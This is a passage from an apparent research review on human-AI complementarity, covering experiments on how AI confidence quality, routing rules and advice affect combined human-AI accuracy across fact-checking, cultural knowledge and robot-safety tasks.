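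Each participant worked with one of five simulated AIs. Four were right 66% of the time and differed only in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The AUC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. The fifth AI was right only 55% of the time but had an AUC of 0.99.

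| AI accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice | Ideal use of advice | Synergy (from the averages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 0.50 | 57 | 67 | 66 | +1 |
| 66 | 0.76 | 55 | 69 | 71 | +3 |
| 66 | 0.89 | 53 | 73 | 75 | +7 |
| 66 | 0.99 | 53 | 78 | 82 | +12 |
| 55 | 0.99 | 57 | 78 | 78 | +21 |

The AIs in the last two rows differ in accuracy but not in the quality of their confidence. The 66% AI was 13 points more accurate than the people it advised, while the 55% AI was 2 points less accurate. Synergy was 9 points higher with the 55% AI, in line with the 2024 pattern. But people with advice scored 78% in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the baseline, a possibility raised in Section 3. Measured against their own unaided scores, people gained slightly more from the 66% AI (25 points against 21).

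Li and Steyvers did not test this contrast. With about 22 people per group, the difference between the two final scores is uncertain by about 5 points either way, so the stronger AI could have been somewhat more useful. They report final accuracy but not effort or how often people switched, so the comparison doesn't show whether people relied less on the weaker AI. Cabrera and colleagues cite earlier work that found people agreed slightly less with an AI when they saw it perform less well, but agreement can fall even if people treat the advice the same way (Section 5).

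### Fixed accuracy, different results

In the first four rows of the table, the AI's accuracy stays at 66%, but people's final accuracy rises from 67% to 78% as the AI's confidence becomes more informative (p < 0.001). Li and Steyvers also calculated synergy separately for each participant. Synergy rose by 0.20 for each unit of AUC, with a standard error of 0.04, so raising AUC from 0.50 to 0.99 added about 10 percentage points (roughly 6 to 14).

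Their model explains why. Suppose a person is right with probability H on every item and knows it. They should follow the AI whenever its confidence implies a better chance than H of being right, and otherwise keep their own answer. Let d be the distance between the AI's average confidence when right and when wrong, in standard deviations on a log-odds scale, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The best achievable accuracy is then

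T = A·[1 − Φ(r)] + H·[A·Φ(r) + (1 − A)·Φ(r + d)]

where r = (logit H − logit A)/d − d/2, and logit p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The first term counts the items on which the person follows the AI and the AI is right. The second counts the items on which the AI is too unsure to follow and the person's own answer is right. The AUC is Φ(d/√2), so an AUC of 0.76 corresponds to a d of about 1.

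The "ideal use" column applies this formula to each group's own starting accuracy. When the confidence is useless, the best policy is to always follow the better partner, which gives 66%. Participants came within 4 points of the ideal in every group. The first group was slightly above it, perhaps by chance or because real people know they are surer of some answers than others.

When the AI's confidence was very informative (an AUC of 0.99), synergy was 12 points even though the AI had a 13-point lead, so a lead of that size does not in itself prevent synergy. But these conditions were unusually favourable, because participants got feedback on every trial and real AIs seldom have an AUC that high. More accurate AIs also tend to have more informative confidence. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUC among language models on a reading-comprehension benchmark. Replacing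 a real AI with a better one would therefore usually change both, and both would usually differ between studies that used different AIs.

### Letting a rule choose

In all these experiments a person made the final decision. The alternative, called routing, is to collect separate answers from the person and the AI and use a rule to choose between them, usually based on the AI's confidence. Neither partner then has to judge the other's advice. Nearly all the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis left the decision to people (Section 1). Vaccaro and colleagues found a pooled synergy of 0.22 for the three experiments that divided the work in advance, but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to show whether dividing the work this way is better.

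Routing gains and loses accuracy on the same items as a person with advice does. If u is the share of items that only the AI gets right and v the share that only people get right (Section 5), then

T = A + p·v − q·u

where p is the share of the v items that the rule gives to people, and q the share of the u items that it gives to people. A perfect rule would have p = 1 and q = 0, and would beat the better partner by whichever of u and v is smaller.

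Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested routing on the task of judging whether 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged every sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual human raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of five or six raters.

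The rule kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the raters' vote, which decided 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the vote 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, a statistically significant gain of 1.6 points over the AI alone (p = 0.012). The true gain may be a little smaller, because Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff from among those that worked best on the same sentences.

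The AI was more accurate overall, but people were more accurate on the 280 sentences the rule gave them, which made those sentences a "human better" task. Jain and colleagues tested whether help from the less accurate AI would improve people's accuracy on these sentences. They tried nine kinds of help with separate groups. Only showing people the web pages and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly raised individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%.

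Raters who saw only this evidence, with the AI's verdict hidden, were more accurate than unaided raters when the verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 84% to 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Combining routing with a majority vote of raters who saw only the evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

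The accuracy gap then changed because the pool of raters improved with practice, from 75.1% to 82.7% unaided, while the AI stayed the same. Routing still beat the AI, at 90.3%, but the evidence no longer helped people on the sentences routed to them (p = 0.647). The version with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than unaided raters (p = 0.004). This fits the 2024 finding that people gain less from an AI when they are better relative to it. However, the comparison wasn't randomised, and the raters who remained may have differed from those who had left.

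### Routing across more tasks

Two later studies tested routing on a wider range of tasks and found much smaller gains. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026) used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On 952 test questions, the AI scored 68.9%, a majority vote of people scored 49.9%, and the best routing rule scored 69.3%. The rule got four more questions right than the AI alone, three of them from one dataset of factual searches. The researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small.

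People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule could have gained far more than 0.4 points. The AI's confidence was a poor predictor of which questions these were. On the three datasets about detecting deception, its AUC was about 0.5, no better than chance.

One result in that study looks stronger than it is. On the 122 questions where the AI was least confident, a statistical model gave an odds ratio of 2.62 for routing over the AI alone (95% interval 1.63 to 4.21). But the raw scores for individual raters were 39.3% with routing and 37.7% for the AI, which implies an odds ratio of only about 1.07. The differences were not significant when majority votes were used instead of individual answers.

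*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026) excluded tasks on which a screening model scored 70% or more, to leave both partners room to improve. Over 3,957 questions, a vote of three people scored 62.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%. Only the vote was right on 12.7% of questions and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so a rule that always chose the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. The table shows how a real rule performed on held-out questions, using both partners' confidence to estimate which was more likely to be right.

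| Questions | People (vote) | Sonnet | Routed (95% interval) | Routed minus the better partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual searches (240) | 80.4 | 81.2 | 86.2 (82 to 90) | +5.0 |
| Cultural knowledge (1,227) | 71.0 | 72.8 | 74.3 (72 to 77) | +1.5 |
| Safe tasks for household robots (511) | 84.7 | 78.3 | 79.3 (76 to 83) | −5.4 |
| Bias and fairness (58) | 37.9 | 84.5 | 79.3 (69 to 90) | −5.2 |
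| All eight datasets (3,163) | 64.6 | 67.0 | 68.0 (66 to 70) | +0.9 |

The overall gain of 0.9 points over Sonnet is statistically significant, as are the gains on factual searches and cultural knowledge. But across the study's 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and pairing, the average result was 0.3 points below the better partner, even using the rule that did best on the test questions for each combination. Someone who has to choose a rule in advance should expect to do worse. The average is lower than the overall gain partly because it compares each dataset with its own better partner, which was sometimes the people.

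The robot tasks show that higher human accuracy doesn't guarantee synergy. People were 6.4 points more accurate than Sonnet at deciding whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it. But when asked repeatedly about an unsafe task, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer every time. A rule based on confidence can't catch such consistent errors. The rule that chose the more confident partner, and broke ties in the AI's favour, picked Sonnet's unanimous wrong answers over 39 correct human ones.

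Other rules hardly used the people's answers. When the AI was Gemini 3 Flash, the rule used in the table always chose the AI's answer and so missed all 418 questions that only the people got right. The AUC of stated confidence was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini, and the AUC of agreement among the three human raters was 0.64. All three are below the 0.76 that gave only 3 points of synergy in the dot experiment.

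An AI's low confidence in its answer is a reason to ask a person only if people do better on such questions. When Sonnet's five attempts at a question disagreed substantially, people did better than Sonnet on cultural knowledge but not on reasoning puzzles. Only the people were right on 33 of these cultural questions, and only Sonnet was right on 17. On the puzzles, only the people were right on 11, and only Sonnet was right on 17.

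Using a vote instead of one person's answer can change which partner is more accurate. On the cultural questions, Gemini scored 67.0%, individual raters 60.2% and a vote of three raters 71.0%. A meta-analyst would class this as "AI better" with individual raters and "human better" with votes, though the raters gave the same answers in both cases. Routing between Gemini and individuals scored 68.2%, slightly above Gemini alone. Routing between Gemini and the vote scored 70.0%, below the vote alone. In this case, synergy was positive when the AI was better and negative when the human vote was better, the reverse of the 2024 pattern.

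### Advice can remove the answers that routing needs

Routing relies on people being right where the AI is wrong, and showing them the AI's answers first can make this less common. The October study compared unaided raters with raters who saw Sonnet's three most likely answers in random order. The accuracy of the human vote barely changed overall (62.5% unaided, 61.7% with the answers), but on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, the vote's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. This cut v, the share of all questions on which only the people were right, from 12.7% to about 7%.

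In a different kind of help, Gemini split each question into smaller ones and filled in most of the answers. This raised the vote's overall accuracy, the usual measure of human augmentation, to 64.5%. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong, the vote's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, so people became less useful as a check on the AI.

These comparisons are observational, because the researchers collected data for each condition in a separate study and can't show that they assigned raters at random. The assistants also had no access to search, while the models used for comparison did on the factual and cultural questions. This difference may explain the study's worst routing failure, in which a rule that combined Gemini with Gemini-assisted raters scored 78.3% on the factual searches, 10.8 points below Gemini alone.
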